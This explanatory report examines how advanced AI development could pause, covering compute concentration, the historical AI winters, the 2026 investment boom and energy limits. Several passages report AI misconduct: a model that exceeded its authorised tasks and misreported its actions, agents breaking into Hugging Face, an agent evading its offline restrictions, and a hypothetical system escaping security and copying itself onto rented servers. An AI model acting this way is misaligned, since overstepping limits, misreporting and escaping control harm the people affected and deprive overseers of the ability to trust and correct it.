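# How advanced AI development could be paused: AI winters, warning shots and coordinated restraint

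## What a pause in AI development is and how one could come about

A pause in AI development is a period in which the organisations that build the most capable AI systems stop building more capable ones. People who argue for a pause are usually concerned about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built such a system, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks (Barnett and Scher, 2025). Barnett and Scher think human extinction is a likely result of carrying on, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, their research agenda for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for a worldwide halt. Development could also stall for reasons unrelated to danger, such as investors losing patience.

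### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically, over and over, until the outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the product after release. Most of the computing goes into pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, and a pause would have to act on these.

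Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and a language model's task is to predict text. Each wrong guess leads to a small correction to the weights. Pretraining runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has broad knowledge, but nobody has yet adapted it to any particular use.

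In reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards it for completing them well. Sometimes the reward is based on the preferences of human raters. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answer, so the developer can run huge numbers of attempts without a human grader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the work after pretraining as needing only moderate computing power. It also finds that, since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from this later work and from extra computation when models are used. A pause that covered only pretraining would therefore miss much of what now drives progress.

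Inference means running a trained model, as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. It now takes more computing power because "reasoning" systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, and because AI agents (models with access to tools such as a web browser) work through long tasks with little supervision. Training can also involve inference. Reinforcement learning requires running the model to produce attempts at a task, so a rule that stopped training but allowed inference would not separate the two cleanly.

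### Why so few organisations can do it

All of this uses compute, the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The chips that do this arithmetic fast enough are expensive. Nvidia's H100 sold for about $34,000 on its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. At that price, 100,000 of them cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings and electricity.

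Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The middle estimates are about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The error bars are wide (DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million), so the order at the top is uncertain. The growth in compute is much less uncertain. OpenAI has disclosed that its capacity, measured in electrical power, grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

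According to that analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from cloud companies, so they depend on those companies' willingness to keep building. Most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a company can halt a famous training run and continue most of its research.

Ownership is about as concentrated as use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Even fewer companies dominate key parts of the supply chain. Nvidia designed the chips behind roughly two thirds of the AI computing capacity in use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all the leading chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory used beside each processor,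 and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

Economists measure market concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy, gives 4,174 for the memory, 8,100 for the step that joins memory and processor, and about 10,000 for ASML's machines. Very few industries of comparable importance are this concentrated. A handful of decisions by companies or governments could therefore cut off the supply of new AI chips.

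This concentration is incomplete, though. Huawei makes AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of that year. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, and at "distillation", in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Distillation requires an existing large model, so it cannot advance the frontier, but it lets others catch up cheaply.

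### What counts as a pause

The word "pause" covers events of very different sizes. In a single-company pause, one developer stops some of its training, testing or releases while its rivals continue. In a general pause, all leading developers stop building more capable models for months or longer, whatever the cause. In a slowdown, development continues, but more slowly than it otherwise would. An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for AI and interest in it collapse after the technology fails to meet expectations. Research continues during a winter with less money and fewer people, so a winter may amount to a general pause or only a deep slowdown.

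A delayed release can also be mistaken for a halt in development. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do and did not always report its actions accurately, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Shelving a release keeps a model from the public, but does not by itself stop the company from using it in-house or training its successor.

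Halting a training run interrupts development at an earlier stage than delaying a release. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It held back its larger RL runs for longer and restarted the biggest on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The next model therefore stopped improving for a while, but smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. Halting a run can also delay a release, but either can happen without the other. The agent that got around its offline restrictions during training on September 20, and whose training run OpenAI then stopped, was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*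 (2026).

A ban on training would bind everyone it covers, including developers who think their own work is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts such a ban, which could last decades. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes what a ban of this type would contain. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. They would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onward, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. People could keep using existing models unless the models were themselves catastrophically dangerous.

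The ban does not work for long unless it also restricts research, because a cap on training compute alone only slows AI development. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a cap below what developers commonly use will not pause development, since better data and algorithms keep improving the models that fit under it.

### Three families of paths

AI development could pause if progress or money ran out. Frontier development depends on spending that grows every year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its budget for 2025. If extra compute stopped yielding better models, or if customers paid too little for them, investors would have reason to stop funding it. The four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, drew up for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* range from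 stagnation to acceleration. This kind of pause would not require anyone to believe that AI is dangerous or to trust a rival, but nothing would prevent development from resuming once somebody found a cheaper method or new capital.

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people to restrain AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical one in the late 2020s, in which a frontier system breaks out of its security measures and copies itself onto rented servers. Governments manage to find and delete every copy, conclude that worse incidents are coming, and begin to slow or stop AI development. This outcome depends on the event being bad enough to alarm people, mild enough to contain, and clear enough that governments blame the development of ever more capable AI. If they blamed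 terrorists or a foreign rival, the same event could just as easily lead them to speed up.

Companies or states could agree to stop. A company or country that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, so most serious proposals involve several parties at once. Such an agreement needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Barnett and Scher distinguish the capacity to stop, which they call an "Off Switch", from the decision to stop, which they call a "Halt". The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide. They argue that a government that doubts the danger could still support building it. That seems right, although a government might reasonably worry about who else would control it.

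One of these paths can make another more likely. An accident might lead to a treaty, and a crash in AI investment might make a treaty easier to sign, since the signatories would give up less. War or sabotage could also stop development, and even the threat of sabotage between rival states might slow it.

Such different cases can be compared on four points: what triggered the stop, who stopped, what they stopped (pretraining, RL, inference, releases, research, or the funding for all of them), and how long the stop lasted and why it ended.

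The third question needs the most care because announcements tend to be less specific than what actually happened. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026, for example, covered some inference as well as training. OpenAI suspended the running of frontier models in its research clusters wherever a model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which were safe to restore. The last question matters because a pause that ends when its cause is fixed differs from one that ends when people lose interest or a rival pulls ahead. Agreements often don't include conditions for ending. Finke reviewed the main arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. Most of them set out how a single state may leave.

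### Why timing matters

A stop counts as a pause in this report only if it comes before superintelligence. This is partly a matter of definition, but a late stop would also be harder to bring about than an early one for practical reasons.

One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work, so progress accelerates. Today a government that wanted to slow research could watch the large training clusters and the fairly few people able to advance the frontier. If models did the research, watching those people would achieve much less. Barnett adds that such models could drive rapid progress in algorithms through inference alone, which is far harder to police than training. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on a single cluster of only a few chips.

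A model is also hard to take back once it exists. The weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, take up around one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A state that deleted its copies of a dangerous model could probably never prove to its rivals that it had deleted all of them.

Meanwhile, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. Barnett collects estimates ranging from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. With the same type of chip and the same length of run, it would take about 400 chips in five years at the threefold rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the sixtyfold rate. Inspectors could not realistically find every cluster that small.

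Those two estimates are so far apart that anyone should be cautious about naming the date by which a stop must come. Barnett, whose institute favours a halt, concedes that governments may be unable to recognise the point of no return when it arrives, and concludes that they should prepare early. Someone who trusts the slow estimate could fairly reply that there is time to wait for better evidence.

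An early stop may end too soon. If developers resume after a year with more chips and new ideas to try, they may reach superintelligence only slightly later than they would have without the pause. How long a pause needs to last depends on what people do with the time and on how hard it is to make such systems safe, which nobody knows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be insufficient.

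## The AI winters of the 1970s and the late 1980s

Histories of AI usually count two "winters" in which funding collapsed, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began around 1987. Many governments and companies stopped funding AI because it had not produced the results they had paid for. Fear of the technology played no part in either winter. It is less clear how much research stopped when the funding did, and at least one historian thinks the first winter never happened.

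### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The first big funding cut came in machine translation, which for the US government mostly meant translating Russian scientific papers into English. In January 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM tested a system on a small set of simple sentences, and the translations read well. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) then supported the field for about a decade. In 1964 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the three agencies jointly funded, began to study whether the work was worthwhile.

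ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put American spending on machine translation up to then at about $20 million, including $11.9 million from the armed services, $6.6 million from the NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins argues in *ALPAC* (1996) that the amount spent on research was closer to $12–13 million, since much of the Air Force's share probably went on computer equipment.

The committee judged machine translation as a buyer would, on quality, cost and need. In one test, people who read raw machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The Air Force had people correct the machine's output, which brought the cost to $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33. There was no shortage of translators either. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about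 300 in an average month. ALPAC concluded that there was no foreseeable prospect of useful machine translation and no urgent need for it. It still wanted the government to fund research on language and computers as a science, and its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, suggested $2.5–3 million a year.

Accounts differ on how suddenly funding ended. Winfred Lehmann, who led the machine translation project at the University of Texas, wrote that the committee's recommendations caused funding to be "abruptly cut off" (Lehmann, in *Machine Translation Resurrected*). Hutchins's dates suggest a slower decline. Projects at Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, before the committee's report came out. Wayne State University's project continued until 1972, and Lehmann's until 1975. Nelson (1967), in a *Science* news report, wrote that the agencies had been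 losing faith and cutting budgets for four or five years.

The Air Force's budget only partly fits that account. It fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $0.6 million in 1962, rose to $2 million in 1964 and dropped to $0.7 million a year later. ALPAC probably hastened a decline that had already begun, and it certainly made recovery harder. Substantial American funding did not return for about twenty years, according to Hutchins, and for much of that time researchers kept quiet about their interest in the subject.

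### The Lighthill report and the American defence cuts

The Science Research Council was the main funder of university science in Britain, as the Stanford AI researcher John McCarthy noted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. By the early 1970s it was receiving more and more applications for AI projects, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted it to buy them an American computer. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished his report in July 1972.

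The council published his survey the following year with replies from other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), in *Lighthill Report*). Lighthill sorted AI into advanced automation (category A), such as machines that read printed characters, computer modelling of the brain and nervous system (category C), and what he called a bridge between them (category B). The bridge category consisted largely of building robots that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. He found respectable progress in automation and brain modelling, though less than people had hoped. He thought the bridge work had disappointed even more and doubted there were good reasons to do it.

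That judgement threatened the whole field. Lighthill held that automation belonged with engineering and brain modelling with biology, so if the work bridging them had no value, the council had no reason to fund artificial intelligence as a separate subject.

Lighthill's opinion may not have been fully independent. Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?* that the council had steered him beforehand, and the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) describes the steer as quite strong. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre.

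The British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, according to an overview accompanying a later edition of the Lighthill report. Research continued on a smaller scale. The next attempt at a major programme began with a review meeting in September 1982, which led to AI's inclusion in the government's Alvey Programme.

American researchers relied on the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department. It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. ARPA awarded the money without formal competition and without asking for specific products in return. In 1973, during the Vietnam era, Congress was worried about military influence over universities and barred the agency from funding work with no direct military use. ARPA became the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA),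 and its grants came with more conditions. In the United States, the trigger was this change in the law, which would have hurt AI even if the research had been going well.

Haigh doubts that these events amounted to a winter. SIGART, the main American association for AI at the time, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the end of the supposed worst years, it had 3,500. SIGART's parent computing society grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so a general boom in computing does not explain the increase. Use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in books also rose throughout the decade.

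These figures measure interest rather than funding, since a person could join an association without having a grant. They are compatible with severe cuts at a few famous laboratories, which Haigh accepts may have suffered. Researchers and graduates of those laboratories later wrote many of the memoirs and gave many of the speeches, which could explain why the 1970s are remembered in the field as worse than they were for most people in it. On this evidence, the first winter was real in Britain and in machine translation, but it is doubtful that there was one across AI in general.

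### The expert-systems boom and its collapse

Expert systems brought money back to AI in the early 1980s. These programs stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate component, the inference engine, applied them to each new case. The best-known example was XCON, which started with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into plans for assembling the machines. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM).

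Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. One founder recalled that new companies seemed to appear every week. Governments also invested, partly out of rivalry. Japan had launched its Fifth Generation project, a high-profile national programme to build a new kind of computer that included work on machines people could address in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who cofounded three expert-system companies, warned that Japan would overtake America in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain and Europe started their own research programmes, Alvey and ESPRIT. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Defense Department spent about $1 billion over ten years. Its planners assumed that existing AI methods would be ready for large military uses once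 the hardware improved, and chose a self-driving vehicle as a test.

Some researchers saw trouble coming. At the field's main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which Strategic Computing and the Japanese project failed, every start-up folded and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." McDermott thought this unlikely, but said some colleagues were calling it the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

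The makers of specialised computers were among the first to fail. Programmers wrote most AI software in a language called Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Incorporated sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it efficiently. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to many more customers at far lower prices. The specialised machines could not compete, and the market for them collapsed in 1987.

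IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the crash of the whole expert-systems market to this dependence on special hardware. That explains the collapse of Lisp machines better than that of the software, because expert systems could also run on ordinary computers. IntelliCorp, a leading supplier, converted its main product for personal computers, and cheaper hardware should have helped firms like it.

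Expert systems were expensive because someone had to interview the experts, write down what they knew as rules and keep the rules up to date. Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that. Customers who had hoped to need fewer experts ended up hiring new ones. The programs also became unreliable when a case fell slightly outside their rules, and they often automated only a small part of a job. Senator points out that doctors, for example, spend little of their day on diagnosis.

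The software firms declined slowly. Other companies bought Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference Corporation in 1999, Teknowledge survived until at least 2007, and IntelliCorp didn't sell its assets until 2019. New investment disappeared much faster, as sales slumped and investors lost interest in AI start-ups.

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme made good progress in speech recognition, but other parts of it disappointed, and the government was already cutting budgets. The agency abandoned the programme's self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Its leaders then let the programme wind down quietly and turned to high-performance computing, so computer science kept support that AI lost. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s, and American researchers could no longer cite it when asking for money.

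Nobody seriously disputes this second winter, but estimates of its length vary. Senator dates its end to the mid-1990s. Haigh describes a two-decade slump, and the conference attendance figures in his later column *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) support him. Attendance peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. The decline was not worldwide. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

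### How a winter happens

Both winters followed roughly the same course. AI research needed costly computers and produced little that anyone would buy, so its leaders had to persuade rich sponsors that a great success was close. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to do any human job in an organisation.

Demonstrations made such claims believable. SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for his 1971 thesis, answered typed questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks, and its conversations were astonishing for the time. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even with blocks. A sponsor who saw only the dialogue could easily conclude that more money would extend the program from blocks to the real world.

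AI programs that worked on small test problems usually failed on realistic ones. A program that searches through possible actions can handle a few blocks, but the number of combinations grows so fast that in a realistic setting the computer runs out of time and memory. Understanding ordinary language also requires a huge amount of background knowledge. Researchers learned this gradually, while their sponsors tended to find out at a review or when budgets were tight.

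The sponsors then withdrew at about the same time. The three agencies funding machine translation had arranged to take advice from a single committee. In Britain, researchers had hardly any other sponsors to ask. In the 1980s, companies, investors and DARPA had all backed much the same methods, and they were disappointed within a few years of each other.

Established professors mostly stayed where they were, but grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for students and junior staff. Companies dropped the AI label and, in the 1990s, used the term "business logic" for programs they would have sold as expert systems in the 1980s. This relabeling makes any winter look deeper than it was, because a count of projects called AI misses the work that continued under another name.

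### What continued, and what ended the winters

Some of the most important research of the period took place outside the field's usual centres. In the 1970s a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek began to treat speech recognition as a statistical problem. They had a computer estimate, from a large collection of text, which word was likely to follow another, instead of trying to write down the rules of English. Much of that text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The loss of faith in AI gave IBM no reason to stop, because the company wanted a new use for its mainframes and did not call the work AI.

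Neural networks also survived, although most AI laboratories had given up on them by the 1970s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of backpropagation, a method that traces an error back through a network of several layers and adjusts the weights in each. Rumelhart worked in a psychology department, and Bell Laboratories trained such networks to read handwritten digits. By 1996 the technology was part of commercial machines that read cheques. Research on reasoning with probabilities continued too, and Judea Pearl published his main book on it in 1988, as the winter was setting in.

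The second winter cut off funding for one approach, and other approaches benefited. Haigh argues that the loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for new ideas. That may be too optimistic, since nobody knows what the lost students and grants would have produced. But the techniques behind today's frontier models descend from work that continued through the winter, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes a funding collapse would halt progress in AI.

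The first winter ended when expert systems appeared to be useful and the Japanese programme frightened other governments into spending on AI. The second ended more gradually, as processing power and storage became cheap, large collections of digital text and images became available, and usable products such as dictation software for home computers appeared by the end of the 1990s. Neural networks remained marginal until a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 drew wide attention to them. Nobody decided in either case that the pause had served its purpose.

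### Why AI was so exposed

A small number of funders could do so much damage because AI had few others to turn to. Haigh thinks the lack of products with clear commercial potential may have been the most important weakness, since it kept a broader range of sponsors away. He compares expert systems with relational databases, the software that most organisations use to store their records. Relational databases also began as bold ideas that nobody was sure would be practical, and start-ups with close links to universities sold them at around the same time as expert systems. The databases did what customers needed and the companies thrived, with Oracle becoming one of the most successful businesses in the world. Expert systems earned some revenue, but too few customers could keep them working.

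Weak hardware was the other condition. The methods that eventually succeeded needed far more computation and data than anyone had at the time. IBM's 1984 speech system was hard even to demonstrate, because a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. The planners of Strategic Computing were right that AI needed better computers, but they expected faster machines to make their existing rule-based programs succeed. The faster machines mostly helped statistical methods and neural networks instead.

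## The investment boom of 2025 and 2026 and what could end it

Investors put about $1 billion into expert systems in 1985. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital equipment from July to September 2026 alone. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). For a third AI winter to occur, this spending would have to fall drastically. That could happen if investors lost patience, the industry ran short of electricity or chips, or bigger models stopped being much better than smaller ones.

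### What the largest companies spend

The four companies plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, mostly on chips and data centres. Amazon and Google have told investors to expect more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Bank of America estimates that the 2027 total could reach $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

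Until recently the companies could pay for all this from their other businesses. In the first nine months of 2025 their operations brought in $144.3 billion more than they invested. In the same period of 2026 the difference was $1.3 billion, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares. In the third quarter only Microsoft had cash left after its investments. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports shortfalls of $33.5 billion at Amazon, $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $2.1 billion at Meta. Meta's shortfall was its first since it joined the stock market in 2012.

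Shareholders have started to object to AI spending. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, the worst trading day in its history, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) links the fall partly to slower growth in Google's search business, so AI spending was not the only cause.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and owe

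Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed to 47%, from 144% the quarter before. The quarterly figures are unaudited (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*).

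Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, followed by an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It had spent $5 billion on compute under short contracts, which cost much more than long ones, and recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a donation programme. Compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion over nine months, more than half of its operating expenses, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

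The much larger net loss for those nine months, $104 billion, is misleading. About $94.3 billion of it came from convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. When Anthropic's value rises, the notes become worth more, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss for the company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) explains that no cash leaves the company when this happens.

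Anthropic's commitments are more serious. By November it had promised to pay $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, in contracts that run as late as 2045. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the amount due in the year to September 2027 at $70.7 billion, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts the amount due before the end of 2030 at about $451.6 billion. That leaves an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. The total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

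OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. It told investors in October 2026 that its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had reached $50 billion, according to Reuters sources cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Axios had reported a figure near $70 billion in September, also from unnamed sources. Both numbers are unaudited, and they may not measure the same thing. Microsoft, which owned roughly a quarter to a third of OpenAI, reported that its share of OpenAI's losses cut its own profit by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025. This implies that OpenAI lost around $10 billion in that quarter. In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's compute commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though OpenAI may have revised those plans since.

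### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock-market debut. Seven suppliers and partners, including Nvidia, Google and TSMC, bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

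The shares closed at about $97, which valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. In early October, prospective buyers had thought the company might be worth $2 trillion, but after Anthropic briefed them on its finances and the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on November 5, they were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion. Investors could evidently become more doubtful about AI and still give Anthropic more money than any company had ever raised in a debut.

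Outside shareholders cannot easily order Anthropic to speed up or stop. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors can influence the company mainly by refusing to give it more money.

### Who would run out of money in a crash

Companies that need new loans or new investors every year would suffer first, including start-ups with little revenue and firms that borrow to build data centres and rent them out. Even some very large companies would have to change their plans. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, intends to raise its capital spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027. It has arranged a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI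 investment boom to the test* (2026). It would struggle to fund its planned spending if lenders pulled back.

OpenAI would probably be in trouble before Anthropic, because it has not yet listed and is still seeking capital. At the end of September, before its listing, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what its contracts require over the next year. Its position weakens later in the decade. Its October sales were equivalent to $81 billion a year, so it must keep growing or keep raising money to pay an average of $117 billion a year.

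If Anthropic lost customers in a crash, it would still be paying for chips under its contracts and would have every reason to use them for research and training. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of infrastructure deals, and those Anthropic cannot cancel make up 70% of the value. Other deals are much easier to leave. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, and either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026).

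A crash could also spread because AI companies' suppliers invest in their own customers. Nvidia, Broadcom and the memory maker Micron all bought Anthropic shares in the private sale, and they supply the chips that Anthropic's money pays for. If Anthropic failed, they would lose both a customer and an investment.

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could keep training models the longest. Their free cash is low because they are building so fast, and they could build more slowly. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four spent about $250 billion in 2024, a level that supported rapid progress. If they halved their 2026 plans, they would still spend around $365 billion. They would also keep their existing hardware, and Google expects a server to last six years. If OpenAI or Anthropic collapsed, one of the four could buy its models cheaply and hire its researchers.

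The effect of a crash on China is harder to predict. Chinese developers have fewer good chips, but their government regards AI as strategically important and might support them through a crash that began on Wall Street. American politicians could also cite AI's strategic importance to justify rescuing an American company.

### Electricity, memory and local opposition

Even well-funded AI developers cannot get a new power station immediately. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's consumption, and the International Energy Agency projected in *Energy and AI* (2025) that they would use about 945 by 2030. The world can generate that much, but a large AI site needs as much power as a city, in one place, within a couple of years, and grid connections often take longer. Some developers are therefore arranging their own supply. Anthropic has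 agreed to spend $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters could not confirm.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated how far training could grow under these limits: electricity, chip production, training data and the delays that arise when very many chips work on one task. Its central conclusion was that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would be feasible by 2030. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits. The estimate predates most of the present boom, but even if it is ten times too high, the largest feasible run would still use about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute.

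The fast memory that AI chips need is also scarce. SK Hynix announced in October 2025 that it had sold its entire production for 2026, and new factories take years to build. Dependence on Taiwan is a worse risk. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that a disruption there could leave it short of compute and that alternatives elsewhere are at an early stage. A war over Taiwan would cut the supply of advanced chips almost at once, although the chips already in data centres would keep working.

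Opposition from people who live near data centres has grown quickly. They object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes in the United States, counted $64 billion of projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Most of these projects were delayed rather than cancelled, and some companies moved elsewhere. By November 2026 scepticism about data centres had become a national issue, and Khaleej Times suggests that it helped the Democrats to their large victory in the midterm elections.

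Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026. Meta and other companies are building large sites there, so a long pause could affect their plans for the end of the decade. But a pause like this only delays sites still waiting for a connection, and developers can look for land in other states or countries. To stop frontier development this way, many governments would have to refuse new sites at the same time, and even then existing data centres could continue to train models.

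### Why some researchers expect a plateau

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks from new technologies, argues that the cost of each further improvement in a model's accuracy rises steeply. He re-examines the scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's size and its accuracy that persuaded companies to build ever larger models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had found that a language model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so halving the error requires multiplying compute by 2²⁰, or about a million. Ord accepts that small reductions in error have brought surprisingly useful new abilities.

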